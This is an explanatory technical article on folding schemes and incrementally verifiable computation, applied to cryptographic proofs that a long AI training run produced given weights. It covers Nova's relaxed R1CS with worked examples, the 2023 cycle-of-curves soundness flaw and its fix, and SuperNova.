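# Folding schemes and incrementally verifiable computation for proofs of long AI training runs

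## What is a step-by-step proof of a training run?

A proof of training is a cryptographic certificate that a particular training procedure produced a particular set of model weights. The developer who trained the model (the prover) creates it, and a regulator, customer or treaty inspector (the verifier) can check it without seeing the weights or the data. Training a large model means repeating one operation, the optimizer step, up to millions of times. In a step-by-step proof, the prover updates a short proof after each optimizer step to show that all the steps so far were correct. Cryptographers call this incrementally verifiable computation (IVC). Folding schemes merge two statements into one, so that each update takes little computation. Most of these schemes rely on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer would break.

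Without such a proof, the obvious way to check a training run is to repeat it. According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the final weights are a nearly deterministic result of the run's settings, random seed and data order, so a re-run would largely settle whether the developer's account is accurate. But it would take as much computing as the original, and the developer would have to hand over data, weights and settings. Re-running only selected stretches takes less computing. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a scheme in which the developer submits a series of checkpoints and the verifier retrains from some of them. The verifier still needs the weights in readable form, and the other stretches go unchecked.

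Proving that a finished model produced a certain answer is already hard. Training is harder to prove because it is long, stateful and often randomized, as the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts it. Careful bookkeeping handles the state and the randomness, and IVC is meant to handle the length.

### Training as one repeated function

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, write a step of language-model training as an optimizer that takes the current weights, the gradient of the loss on a batch of text, a learning rate and some state of its own, and returns new weights. If everything that one step passes to the next goes into a single object z, the whole run becomes

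zᵢ₊₁ = F(zᵢ, dataᵢ).

Here F is the step function: the forward pass, the backward pass that computes gradients, and the update. The object z is the training state, and it has to hold:

- the weights;
- the optimizer's moments (AdamW, a standard optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, so these take up twice as much room as the weights themselves);
- the position in the data and the step count, on which the learning rate usually depends;
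- the random seed, or the current state of the random number generator, which fixes things like dropout and shuffling.

Omitting any of this state from z creates a security hole. If z lacked the moments, for example, the prover could invent new ones at every step. Because the moments largely determine the update, the prover could then move the weights almost anywhere while each step still passed the check. Including the seed in z makes F deterministic, which gives "correct" an exact meaning.

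The state is also large, about three billion numbers for a model with a billion weights, so the verifier handles only a short digest of it.

### The cryptographic parts

Proof systems compute in a finite field, which consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with addition and multiplication wrapping round at p. With p = 7, 5 + 4 = 2 and 3 × 5 = 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5. This arithmetic is exact, and two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a test at one random point can expose a false claim. Neural networks use fractions, which are usually handled with fixed-point arithmetic, where every number is multiplied by a scale factor and rounded. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) found that rounding to the nearest value instead of towards zero improved accuracy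 by up to 11%. An ordinary training run uses floating-point arithmetic on GPUs, which is a slightly different computation from its fixed-point version, so proving the fixed-point version afterwards does not prove the original run. The developer has to train in the arithmetic that the proof covers, or encode floating-point rounding exactly, which takes more computation.

A circuit is a computation written out as a fixed list of additions and multiplications in the field. The prover supplies all the intermediate values, which must satisfy equations called constraints. Checking a value is often easier than computing it. To show that b is a/c rounded to the nearest whole number, the prover supplies b and a remainder r, and the circuit checks that 2a + c = 2c·b + r, with r at least 0 and less than 2c. To show that m is the larger of a and b, the circuit checks that (m − a)(m − b) = 0, which forces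 m to equal one of them, and that neither m − a nor m − b is negative. For functions with no simple equation, such as exponentials, the circuit uses lookup tables. The prover's private values (weights, activations, gradients) form the witness, and proving time grows with the number of constraints.

A commitment is a short digest that fixes a value before anyone reveals it. The simplest kind is a hash, the output of a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. To commit to a large dataset, the prover builds a Merkle tree by splitting the data into chunks, hashing neighbouring pairs together, and repeating this on the resulting hashes until only one, the root, remains. To show that a chunk belongs to the dataset, the prover reveals the neighbouring hash at each level up to the root, which takes 20 hashes for a million chunks. A training circuit can check these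 hashes for every batch it uses, so that all the data must come from the committed set.

A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a short, one-message proof that the prover knows a witness satisfying a circuit. An honest prover always succeeds, and a property called knowledge soundness guards against dishonest ones. *Recursive Composition and Bootstrapping for SNARKs and Proof-Carrying Data* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2012) describes this property using a hypothetical program, the extractor, that could efficiently recover a valid witness from any efficient prover that convinces the verifier. Many SNARKs are also zero-knowledge, meaning that the proof leaks nothing about the witness. SNARKs are called "arguments" because they promise less than a mathematical proof does. Convincing SNARKs for false statements exist, but the security claim is that nobody with feasible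 computing power can find one.

Many of these systems are built around the sumcheck protocol, which lets a prover convince a verifier of the sum of a polynomial g over all inputs made of 0s and 1s. If g has m variables, the sum has 2ᵐ terms, but the protocol takes only m short rounds. For example, suppose g(x, y) = 3x + 2xy + y, working modulo 101. Its values at the four inputs are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the prover claims a sum of 10.

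1. The prover adds up over y only and sends the resulting polynomial in x, which is 8x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claim: 1 + 9 = 10.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and sends it. The claim is now that g(5, y), summed over y, equals 8·5 + 1 = 41.
3. The prover sends g(5, y) = 11y + 15. The verifier checks that 15 + 26 = 41 and picks another random number, say 3.
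4. One claim remains, that g(5, 3) = 48, and the verifier evaluates g at that single point, or asks the prover to open a commitment there.

A prover who claimed 11 at the start would have to send a false line in the first round. Two different lines cross at most once, so the verifier misses the lie in that round only if it happens to pick the crossing point. The chance of that is at most 1 in 101 here, and much smaller in the larger fields used in practice. The protocol suits neural networks because matrix products make up most of their arithmetic, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum. Liang and colleagues prove their matrix products this way.

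Sumcheck as described needs a live verifier to pick the random numbers. The Fiat–Shamir transformation replaces the verifier's choices with hashes. The prover hashes everything sent so far and uses the output as the next challenge, and anyone can later recompute the hashes. The prover must still fix each message before seeing the challenge, which is the purpose of the random choice. But a cheating prover can now try different messages in private until one hashes to a challenge that lets the false claim pass. In the toy example, about a hundred variants of the false first message would be enough. Real systems therefore draw challenges from sets of around 2¹²⁸ elements, which makes the search infeasible.

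### Valiant's definition

Valiant introduced IVC in 2008 in *Incrementally Verifiable Computation or Proofs of Knowledge Imply Time/Space Efficiency*. He imagined a calculation that takes many human generations. Each generation inherits the current memory state and wants assurance that its ancestors made no mistake, since otherwise it might abandon the project. Valiant asked for a way to turn any program into one that regularly outputs its memory state with a short proof that the state is right, without using much more memory or time than the original.

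For a step function F, a current version of the definition has two algorithms. The prover takes the step number i, the starting state z₀, the current state zᵢ, its proof πᵢ and the next data, and returns zᵢ₊₁ with a new proof πᵢ₊₁. The verifier takes i, z₀, zᵢ and πᵢ, and accepts or rejects. They have to satisfy three conditions:

- Completeness: if the prover follows the rules, the verifier accepts after every step.
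- Knowledge soundness: from any efficient prover that gets a proof accepted for zᵢ, an extractor could recover data that really lead from z₀ to zᵢ in i applications of F.
- Succinctness: the size of πᵢ, and the time to check it, do not depend on i.

Valiant's soundness condition was simpler. His program takes no input along the way, so the condition only requires that no feasible adversary can get a wrong memory state accepted. Training needs knowledge soundness because each step consumes data that the verifier never sees. A hash function has far more possible inputs than outputs, so proving only that some dataset exists that hashes to the given root and leads to the given weights would establish almost nothing. The proof has to show that the developer knows such a dataset.

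The theory took several years to become usable. Valiant's construction relied on an unproved assumption about a certain kind of short proof. Chiesa and Tromer extended the idea in 2010 to many parties passing data and proofs to one another, but their construction needed a trusted source of signatures. Bitansky and colleagues then showed that IVC can be built from any publicly verifiable SNARK, given a collision-resistant hash. IVC for deterministic computations can also be built from Learning with Errors, a standard assumption about lattices. Research continues, partly because of AI. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) extends IVC to computations that consult outside sources, such as a database or a human judge. Training on live human ratings would probably need this extension, but pre-training on a fixed dataset does not, because the developer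 can commit to all the inputs beforehand.

### Why not one proof for the whole run?

The direct approach, writing the entire run as one circuit and making a single SNARK for it, would take too much memory. The prover has to store every intermediate value of the computation and then run global operations, such as Fourier transforms, over all of them. *Scalable Zero Knowledge via Cycles of Elliptic Curves* (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, 2016) compares the memory two systems need to prove programs on a simple 32-bit processor. A single-proof system needed about 3.1 MB of main memory for every instruction executed, while the paper's incremental system needed 993 MB plus a 55 MB key, whatever the length of the program. The single-proof system would need about 3 terabytes for a million instructions, which a real processor executes in a tiny fraction of a second.

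Training makes the memory problem much worse. The state of a billion-weight model under AdamW takes up 24 GB at eight bytes per number. Over 100,000 steps, the states add up to 2.4 petabytes, not counting activations or gradients. The prover could save memory by storing less of the trace and recomputing parts as needed, but this would take much more time.

A middle option is to prove each step separately and publish all the proofs, with the digest at the end of one step matching the digest at the start of the next. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues do essentially this, batch by batch. This solves the memory problem, but the number of proofs grows with the length of the run. At the 10 milliseconds they report for checking one proof, checking a million would take nearly three hours. A regulator could accept that, but it is less attractive for a certificate that every customer should be able to check.

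IVC keeps the memory use of the step-by-step approach and ends with one short proof. To make πᵢ₊₁, the prover needs only the witness for the current step and the previous proof, and can discard everything older. For a frontier model, though, one step is still a very large computation. Each checkpoint also comes with a valid proof. The training system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) gives the developer a proof after each iteration, and the developer need not decide the number of iterations in advance. This fits how people train models, since they stop early, go back to an earlier checkpoint, or hand the model to another team for further training.

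### Recursive verification and its price

Valiant's construction works because checking a proof is itself a computation, so a prover can prove that it checked one. Given one proof that a program gets from state A to state B and another that it gets from B to C, the prover makes a new proof that it has seen valid proofs of both. The new proof is as short as either of the old ones and covers the whole stretch from A to C. Valiant merged proofs in a binary tree, so after any number of steps up to a million, at most 20 proofs cover the whole history.

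The simpler chain version, which is the baseline for later work, uses recursive verification, with the same circuit at every step. At step i + 1, the circuit runs the SNARK verifier on πᵢ and checks that zᵢ₊₁ = F(zᵢ, dataᵢ). The new proof, πᵢ₊₁, is a SNARK for this circuit.

This construction depends on knowledge soundness. Convincing proofs of false statements exist, even if nobody can find them, so proving that a valid proof of the earlier steps exists would not show that those steps were correct. The prover must instead prove that it had such a proof. An extractor can then recover πᵢ from whoever made πᵢ₊₁, use that to recover πᵢ₋₁, and so on back to the start. Valiant also pointed out that security arguments for Fiat–Shamir usually treat the hash as a perfectly random function that everyone can query but nobody can write down, while a circuit that checks a proof has to contain the hash's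 actual code. He therefore had to conjecture that his scheme stays secure with a real hash function.

In practice, this is slow because every step must include a full verifier circuit. A SNARK verifier may run in a few milliseconds on a desktop computer, but that is still millions of machine cycles, each of which must be turned into constraints. With elliptic-curve SNARKs, the verifier's arithmetic also takes place in a different field from the circuit's, and the two fields cannot be the same. Ben-Sasson and colleagues got around this with a cycle of curves, two elliptic curves that each work in the other's field, and so built the first practical recursive system. It took 26.2 seconds per processor instruction, against roughly 0.05 seconds for the single-proof system, so avoiding the memory limit made proving about 500 times slower.

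That factor overstates the problem for training. The verifier circuit has a roughly fixed size, so it is much larger than a single processor instruction but would not be much larger than an optimizer step with billions of multiplications. But *LatticeFold & its Applications to Succinct Proof Systems*, by Boneh and Chen, identifies two sources of overhead in recursion, the verifier circuit and the work of making a complete SNARK at every step. The second grows with the size of the step. On an image classifier with 10 million weights, Abbaszadeh and colleagues found generic recursive proofs 24 times slower than their own recursion, which they had designed around gradient descent. *Nova*, by Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla, uses folding to remove the need for a SNARK at each step.

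### What a valid proof establishes

The public information for a run of n steps is the step function F, the number n, and digests of the starting state, the dataset and the final weights. If the verifier accepts the proof, it establishes, up to the security of the cryptography, that the developer knows a starting state and a dataset matching their digests. It also establishes that applying F to that starting state n times, with batches taken from that dataset in the prescribed order, produces weights matching the final digest.

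The starting weights have to be a public checkpoint or follow from a random seed by a public rule. If the proof begins from an arbitrary committed state, it will be valid but will not reveal any earlier training. A developer could then train on privately scraped data first and only afterward on an approved dataset, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* warns. The developer should not be free to choose the seed either, and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, give a method for committing to it verifiably in advance. Nor should the developer choose the order of the data, since that choice can be used to manipulate the result. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues derive the order from a public source of random bits.

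The data digest identifies an exact string of bytes but doesn't show whether the developer had any right to them. Comparing hashes will also miss a lightly edited copy of a banned text, because changing one word changes the hash completely. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) attributes this weakness to cryptographic disclosure in general. To help address these gaps, the developer can run an agreed audit function, such as a search for copyrighted works, on the same committed data and prove the result. This second proof covers only what the function checks for. Poisoned data, which someone has doctored to corrupt the model, can pass through an honest training run, and the training proof will still be valid.

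The proof also doesn't rule out other runs. A developer with a valid proof for one model may have trained ten more on the same chips. For arms control, this is probably the largest gap, and no improvement in the proof system will close it, because closing it requires knowing what else the hardware was doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assigns negative claims, such as the claim that no other model was trained, to compute accounting, for instance by a tamper-proof processor that records all the work done on a chip.

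A correct training run can still produce a bad model. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical with current techniques to prove every backward pass of a large language model, and instead prove how well the trained model performs. The developer commits to the weights, an auditor then picks test sequences, and the developer proves the model's score on them. The computation needed for this proof does not depend on how long training took. However, the proof does not show what data the model was trained on, which is often what the verifier wanted to know.

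Finally, the certificate applies only to weights with a particular digest, so a company can hold a valid certificate while its public service runs a different model. To rule this out, the company would need to provide a proof of inference for each answer, made against the same digest.

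## How does Nova fold two training steps into one?

After each optimizer step, Nova's prover merges the statement "this step applied F correctly" into a running statement about all the earlier steps, and it makes a SNARK only for the final merged statement. The folding scheme, designed by Kothapalli and colleagues, takes two statements of the same form, each with its witness, and returns one statement of that form with a witness of the same size. The merged statement is true if both originals were true, and false (except with negligible probability) if either was false. Folding therefore leaves one statement to check instead of two, but the prover must still prove that statement.

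Nova merges two statements by doing little more than adding a multiple of one list of numbers to another. The difficult part is writing the statements in a form that the addition preserves.

### A training step as a list of multiplications

Nova takes circuits in a format called a rank-1 constraint system (R1CS). The prover lists every value in the computation, followed by the constant 1, in a vector Z (a capital letter, because z is the training state). Each constraint says that one weighted sum of the entries of Z, times another weighted sum, equals a third. Putting the weights into three matrices A, B and C, with one row for each constraint, turns the whole circuit into

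AZ ∘ BZ = CZ,

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The matrices describe the step function and stay the same throughout the run. Only Z changes from step to step.

A model with one weight is enough to show how folding works. Its prediction is a = w·x, its target is y, and its loss is (a − y)². The gradient of the loss is 2(a − y)·x, so with b = (a − y)·x and a learning rate of 1, the update is w′ = w − 2b. There are two constraints:

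- w·x = a
- (a − y)·x = b

The update is only a weighted sum, so it needs no constraint, and the circuit can use w − 2b wherever the new weight appears. The vector is Z = (w, x, y, a, b, 1). In the row for the second constraint, A picks out a − y, B picks out x and C picks out b.

All arithmetic here is modulo 97. Step 1 starts from w = 3 with x = 2 and y = 1, which gives a = 6, b = 10 and w′ = 3 − 20 = −17 ≡ 80. Step 2 starts from w = 80 with x = 1 and y = 4, which gives a = 80, b = 76 and w′ = 25.

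### Why adding two solutions fails

The natural way to merge two solutions, computing Z₁ + r·Z₂ for a random number r, can break the constraints even when both steps are honest. The random factor stops a dishonest prover from arranging for an error in one step to cancel an error in the other. With r = 5, the merged values are w = 15, x = 7, y = 21, a = 18 and b = 2. The first constraint fails because w·x is 105, or 8 modulo 97, while a is 18. The second fails because (18 − 21)·7 is 76 modulo 97, while b is 2.

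The trouble comes from multiplication. In the first constraint, the left side becomes

(w₁ + r·w₂)(x₁ + r·x₂) = w₁x₁ + r(w₁x₂ + w₂x₁) + r²·w₂x₂,

while the right side is only a₁ + r·a₂. The left side has extra products that mix the two steps, and it multiplies the step 2 product by r² where the right side multiplies a₂ by r. In addition, the last entry of the merged vector is 1 + r, when the format requires it to be 1.

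### Relaxed R1CS and the cross-term

Kothapalli and colleagues loosened the format just enough to absorb these leftovers. A relaxed R1CS has a number u and an error vector E with one entry per constraint, and requires

AZ ∘ BZ = u·CZ + E,

with u in place of the 1 at the end of Z. An ordinary R1CS is the special case with u = 1 and E = 0, so every fresh training step already has the relaxed form.

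To fold two relaxed solutions, set Z = Z₁ + r·Z₂ and u = u₁ + r·u₂. Multiplying out the left side gives

AZ ∘ BZ = AZ₁ ∘ BZ₁ + r(AZ₁ ∘ BZ₂ + AZ₂ ∘ BZ₁) + r²·AZ₂ ∘ BZ₂,

and the main term on the right is

u·CZ = u₁·CZ₁ + r(u₁·CZ₂ + u₂·CZ₁) + r²·u₂·CZ₂.

E has to be the difference between the two. Both originals satisfy their own relaxed equations, so the terms without r leave E₁ and the terms with r² leave E₂. The terms with a single r leave the cross-term

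T = AZ₁ ∘ BZ₂ + AZ₂ ∘ BZ₁ − u₁·CZ₂ − u₂·CZ₁,

and the new error vector is E = E₁ + r·T + r²·E₂. *Jolt Atlas* (2026), a system for proving a trained model's answers, uses the same relaxed equation and the same cross-term in one of its components.

For the one-weight model, the entries of T are

- 3·1 + 80·2 − 80 − 6 = 77
- 5·1 + 76·2 − 76 − 10 = 71

Both steps are fresh, so E₁ and E₂ are zero and E is 5·(77, 71), or (94, 64) modulo 97.

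| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Folded, r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 3 | 80 | 15 |
| x | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| y | 1 | 4 | 21 |
| a | 6 | 80 | 18 |
| b | 10 | 76 | 2 |
| u | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| E | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (94, 64) |

Both relaxed constraints now hold. For the first, w·x = 8 and u·a + 94 = 108 + 94 = 202, which is also 8 modulo 97. For the second, (a − y)·x = 76 and u·b + 64 = 12 + 64 = 76.

Suppose the prover writes b = 77 instead of 76 in step 2, so that the new weight becomes 23 instead of 25. The folded b becomes 7, the second entry of T becomes 70 and the second entry of E becomes 59. The left side of the second constraint is still 76, but the right side is 6·7 + 59 = 101, or 4 modulo 97, so the check fails.

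A cheating prover could, however, choose a dishonest T. With 65 as the second entry of T, the error entry would be 5·65, or 34 modulo 97, and the right side would be 42 + 34 = 76, so the false step would pass. This works only because the prover knew that r would be 5. With r = 6 and the same T, the two sides are 2 and 8. In general, the mismatch is a quadratic polynomial in r, so for any fixed T at most two values of r (here 0 and 5) can make the false step pass. The prover therefore has to commit to T before learning r. In a field of realistic size, the chance that r is one of those two values is negligible.

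If the prover could choose the error vector E freely, any list of numbers would satisfy the relaxed equation, because E could make up the difference. Nova prevents this by requiring u = 1 and E = 0 in every new step and letting E change afterwards only through the folding formula.

### Folding digests instead of witnesses

So far the verifier would need to see Z₁ and Z₂, which contain the weights and all the intermediate values. Nova gives the verifier commitments to them instead. The commitments have to be homomorphic, so that combining two commitments gives a commitment to the combined vectors.

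The usual choice is the Pedersen commitment. To commit to a vector (v₁, …, vₙ), the prover raises fixed public elements g₁, …, gₙ of a group to these powers and multiplies the results. A small version uses 7 and 5 modulo 389. Both numbers return to 1 at the 97th power, so the exponents behave like numbers modulo 97. Committing only to w and x, to keep things short, the digests are:

- step 1: 7³·5² = 17
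- step 2: 7⁸⁰·5¹ = 7

A verifier who knows only the digests 17 and 7 can fold them with r = 5 by computing 17·7⁵, which is 193 modulo 389. Committing directly to the folded values w = 15 and x = 7 gives 7¹⁵·5⁷, which is also 193 modulo 389, so the verifier has the correct digest of the folded vector without having seen any weights.

A commitment must also be binding, meaning that nobody can open it in two ways. The small example is not binding, because the pair (1, 0) also has the digest 7. Anyone who knows both openings can set 7⁸⁰·5 equal to 7 and find that 5 = 7¹⁸, where the exponent 18 is the discrete logarithm of 5 to the base 7. Similarly, anyone who could open a large Pedersen commitment in two ways could find a discrete logarithm relation between the g's, so the commitment is binding as long as such relations are infeasible to find. A large quantum computer could find them.

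Real systems use points on an elliptic curve instead of powers modulo 389. An elliptic curve has a rule for adding two points to get a third, and multiplying a point by a number (a scalar multiplication) means adding it to itself that many times. A commitment is the sum v₁·G₁ + … + vₙ·Gₙ. The prover also adds a random multiple of one further point, so that nobody can test guesses about the vector against its digest. According to Chen and Boneh's *LatticeFold & its Applications*, the numbers are about 256 bits long, and the digest is a single point (two such numbers), however long the vector is.

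With these commitments, one fold goes as follows. W stands for the private part of Z, and the public part stays in the open.

1. The prover computes T and sends Com(T), its commitment.
2. The verifier replies with a random r. In the non-interactive version, r is a hash of the two statements and Com(T).
3. Both compute the merged statement: u = u₁ + r·u₂, Com(W) = Com(W₁) + r·Com(W₂) and Com(E) = Com(E₁) + r·Com(T) + r²·Com(E₂). They combine the public parts in the same way.
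4. The prover alone computes the merged witness, W = W₁ + r·W₂ and E = E₁ + r·T + r²·E₂.

The verifier handles a few points and numbers, whether the step has two constraints or two billion.

The security proof has to show that a prover who can produce valid merged witnesses must have had valid witnesses for both originals. To recover them, the extractor runs the prover several times with the same Com(T) but different values of r. In the example, r = 5 gives a folded weight of 15, and r = 6 gives 95. The difference is w₂ = 80, and 15 − 5·80 then gives w₁ = 3. Recovering the error vectors takes three runs, because E depends on the three unknowns E₁, T and E₂. The commitments must also be binding, because otherwise the prover could use different vectors in different runs and the recovered values would be meaningless.

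### From one fold to a whole run

Folding shows that each step is correct on its own, but not that it starts from the weight the previous step produced. A prover could have started step 2 from w = 50 instead of 80, computed correctly from there, and still folded the result.

To link the steps, Nova wraps the step function in a larger, augmented circuit. In a single-curve version, this circuit takes the current training state zᵢ, the next batch of data, the accumulator's statement (covering all the steps folded so far) and the latest step's statement, which is still waiting. It then does four things:

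1. It checks that the waiting statement's public output is the hash of the step number i, the starting state z₀, the current state zᵢ and the accumulator's statement.
2. It checks that the waiting statement is fresh, with u = 1 and a commitment to E = 0.
3. It folds the waiting statement into the accumulator, using only the digests.
4. It computes zᵢ₊₁ = F(zᵢ, dataᵢ) and outputs the hash of i + 1, z₀, zᵢ₊₁ and the new accumulator's statement.

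Running this circuit produces a new statement, "the augmented circuit ran correctly", which the next step folds into the accumulator. Folding therefore runs one step behind training. At the first step there is nothing to fold, so the accumulator starts as a statement of all zeros, which satisfies the relaxed equation.

The hash links the steps. If step 2 had started from w = 50, the hash in step 1's output would not match, and no valid witness for the augmented circuit could exist. The circuit's public output contains a hash of the new accumulator instead of the full accumulator because the next step folds that output into the accumulator, which would then have to fit inside one of its own parts. The hash is short enough to fit, and the prover supplies the full accumulator again at the next step.

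The verifier receives the last accumulator and the last waiting statement, each with its witness. It then checks the hash, that the waiting statement is fresh, and that both witnesses satisfy their equations. The size of this proof depends on the size of a step but not on the number of steps. The proof is not private, because the witnesses can reveal weights and data.

### What a fold costs

At each step, the prover's main work is to commit to two long vectors, the step's witness and the cross-term. The prover does not need the Fourier transforms that many SNARKs require. Kothapalli and colleagues tested steps of up to about a million constraints on a machine with 16 processor cores. The largest steps took roughly a second each, or about a microsecond per constraint. *Proof of Source of Funds* (2026), a system for proving where the money in a cryptocurrency wallet came from, uses Nova on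 a larger circuit. Each transfer in the wallet's history is one step of about 6.64 million constraints, and each step takes about 1.8 seconds, or 0.27 microseconds per constraint. If these rates held for much larger circuits, a training step with a billion constraints would take between 5 and 17 minutes.

In the paper's current version, the recursion adds only about 10,000 constraints (multiplication gates) per step, or 1% of a million-constraint step. Recursively verifying a compact SNARK that needs a trusted setup for each circuit adds more than ten times as many, and verifying one that needs no trusted setup adds more than a hundred times as many. The version that Kothapalli and colleagues presented in 2022 reported about 20,000, of which 12,362 were for scalar multiplications on the curve. Each step needs only two of these multiplications, r·Com(W) and r·Com(T), because a fresh step has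 E = 0 and the r² term drops out.

For training, though, the figure of 10,000 is too low because it assumes a small state. The augmented circuit hashes the state twice, once to check the old state and once to output the new one. A billion-weight model's state contains three billion numbers, and an optimizer step can change nearly all of them. Even at one constraint per number, far fewer than real hash functions need, the two hashes would add six billion constraints to every step. A practical system would have to carry the state from step to step with fewer constraints.

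### The final proof

At the end, the prover folds the last waiting statement into the accumulator, so that only one statement is left. To get a short and private proof, it then makes one SNARK showing that it knows a valid witness for the accumulator. An off-the-shelf SNARK would be impractical because its circuit would have to recompute the commitments, with at least one scalar multiplication for every entry of the witness. Kothapalli and colleagues instead adapted Spartan, an existing SNARK that uses the sumcheck protocol and can treat the Pedersen commitments to W and E directly as commitments to polynomials.

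For a step of about a million constraints, the final compressed proof is 8 to 9 kilobytes, about 7,400 times smaller than the uncompressed one. Producing it takes about 24 times as long as folding one step. Compressing after every 24 steps would roughly double the total proving time, but compressing once at the end of a 100,000-step run adds almost nothing. Folding cannot extend the compressed proof, so a developer who wants to continue training has to keep the uncompressed accumulator. Another team taking over from a checkpoint needs the accumulator's witness as well as the training state, so the developer has to trust that team with what the witness reveals.

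The final proof is short but not always quick to check. With ordinary Pedersen commitments, checking time grows in proportion to the size of one step, which for a large model could be a burden on a regulator. The software library that Kothapalli and colleagues maintain offers a version of Spartan that processes the step circuit once in advance, so the verifier's time no longer depends on the circuit's size. The library can pair it with another commitment scheme, HyperKZG, which needs a trusted setup. Somebody has to generate the public parameters from secret randomness and then destroy the secret, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs. Rival states exchanging a proof could have trouble agreeing on who runs the setup.

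### Why the circuit needs two curves

The mismatch between fields that slows recursive verification affects folding too. The coordinates of an elliptic curve's points belong to its base field, while the numbers that multiply those points belong to its scalar field. A Pedersen commitment multiplies points by the witness values, so the circuit has to work in the scalar field. But the commitment is a point with coordinates in the base field, so when the augmented circuit folds two commitments, it has to do base-field arithmetic using scalar-field constraints.

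For the curve BN254, the sizes of the two fields are 77-digit primes that share their first 38 digits. Arithmetic in the two fields still differs, because numbers wrap round at different points. A circuit can emulate the other field's arithmetic by splitting each number into pieces and tracking the carries, but this takes many constraints per multiplication, and one scalar multiplication on a curve involves thousands of field multiplications. A curve whose two fields were the same would avoid the problem, but discrete logarithms on such curves are easy to compute.

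Nova therefore uses a cycle of curves, as Ben-Sasson and colleagues did, so that each curve's base field is the other's scalar field. Its library supports three cycles:

- Pallas and Vesta, together called the Pasta curves. The company behind the cryptocurrency Zcash designed them for its own recursive proof system, as it explains in ECC's *The Pasta Curves for Halo 2 and Beyond*.
- BN254 and Grumpkin. BN254 supports pairings, an extra operation on points that HyperKZG requires. Grumpkin was made to match it, and docs.rs' *Crate ark_grumpkin* lists its base and scalar fields as BN254's scalar and base fields.
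- secp and secq.

With a cycle, Nova needs two augmented circuits, one for each field. The main circuit runs the step function. The helper circuit usually does no useful computation of its own and exists only to fold. Each circuit folds the other's statements, because those are the commitments whose coordinates lie in its own field. One training step then has two halves:

1. The main circuit computes the next training state and folds the latest helper statement into the helper accumulator. Running it produces a new main statement.
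2. The helper circuit folds that main statement into the main accumulator. Running it produces a new helper statement.

The prover ends the step with two accumulators and one waiting helper statement.

To link the steps, the main circuit outputs a hash of the training state and the helper accumulator, and the next run of the main circuit has to check it. Because the helper circuit runs in between, every statement carries two public hashes, its own new one and one passed along unchanged from the other circuit. If no later run checks a hash, the prover can put in whatever values it likes.

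### The 2023 flaw

The library's verifier did not check one of these hashes. The original Nova paper described a single-curve version and proved it secure, but did not fully specify the two-curve version that the library used. In 2023, about two years after the library came out, Nguyen, Boneh and Setty fully specified the two-curve version in *Revisiting the Nova Proof System on a Cycle of Curves* and found that a dishonest prover could forge proofs for it.

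The faulty verifier took the two accumulators, the latest helper statement and, unnecessarily, the latest main statement. zkSecurity's *The zero-knowledge attack of the year might just have happened* (2023) explains that this extra statement led the verifier to check the wrong hash. It compared the main statement's own hash with the helper accumulator, and the helper statement's own hash with the main accumulator, but never checked the hashes that the statements passed along. Nothing tied one statement-accumulator pair to the other, so the two could come from unrelated runs.

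Fractalyze's *Nova over Cycles of Curves* goes through the attack:

1. The attacker invents a helper statement that has no valid witness. The hash that it passes along matches an arbitrary training state and a junk helper accumulator. Its own hash matches an empty main accumulator.
2. The attacker runs the main circuit on these inputs. The hashes match, and the circuit folds only digests, so it cannot detect that the helper statement is false. The result is a true main statement and a worthless helper accumulator.
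3. The attacker runs the helper circuit on the true main statement and the empty main accumulator. Both are valid, so this gives a true helper statement and a valid main accumulator. The attacker keeps these two and throws the rest away.
4. The attacker does the same with the circuits swapped, to get a true main statement and a valid helper accumulator.

The four items that remain pass every check. Nguyen and colleagues used the attack to forge a proof of 2⁷⁵ rounds of MinRoot, a deliberately slow function, in 1.46 seconds. At a billion rounds per second, the real computation would take over a million years. The same attack on a training proof would have let a developer take any weights, apply one genuine optimizer step to them and certify the result as the outcome of a million steps.

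The repair is a small change to the verifier, which no longer accepts the extra main statement and now checks both hashes in the helper statement. The statement's own hash must match the main accumulator, and the hash it passes along must match the training state and the helper accumulator. This stops the attack because the true helper statement from the third move contains a hash of the worthless accumulator, so the attacker can no longer replace that accumulator with a good one. Nguyen and colleagues proved the repaired version secure, and the library adopted it. The survey *SoK* (2024) describes the original flaw as breaking soundness completely. The flaw did not affect the folding scheme itself.

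## What do later elliptic-curve folding schemes add?

Nova folds statements about one fixed circuit, one new step at a time, and its prover commits to two long vectors at every step. Each of these limits adds proving time on a training run. Later schemes keep Nova's basic operation of adding a random multiple of one witness to another, but change other parts of the scheme. They were mostly designed for blockchains and simulated processors, so most of the savings for training have to be estimated from their reported performance figures.

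### Steps of different kinds

Some steps of a training run need a different circuit from the ordinary optimizer step. The developer may occasionally evaluate the model on held-out text, or switch to longer training texts late in the run, which changes the sizes of the matrices and therefore the circuit. (A change in the learning rate needs no new circuit, because F can compute the rate from the step count.) With Nova, the developer would have to put every variant into a single circuit and process the whole circuit at every step. If an optimizer step takes a billion constraints and an evaluation takes five billion, every step would take six billion, even if only one step in 1,000 is an evaluation.

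In *SuperNova*, Kothapalli and Setty replace the single step function with a list of functions and a selector, φ, that picks one for each step. They call this non-uniform IVC. Two statements can fold together only if they are about the same circuit, so the prover keeps a separate accumulator for each function. The augmented circuit folds the previous step's statement into the accumulator for that step's function, then computes φ to record which function is running now. The hash that links the steps covers this record and all the accumulators, so the prover cannot fold a statement into the wrong accumulator.

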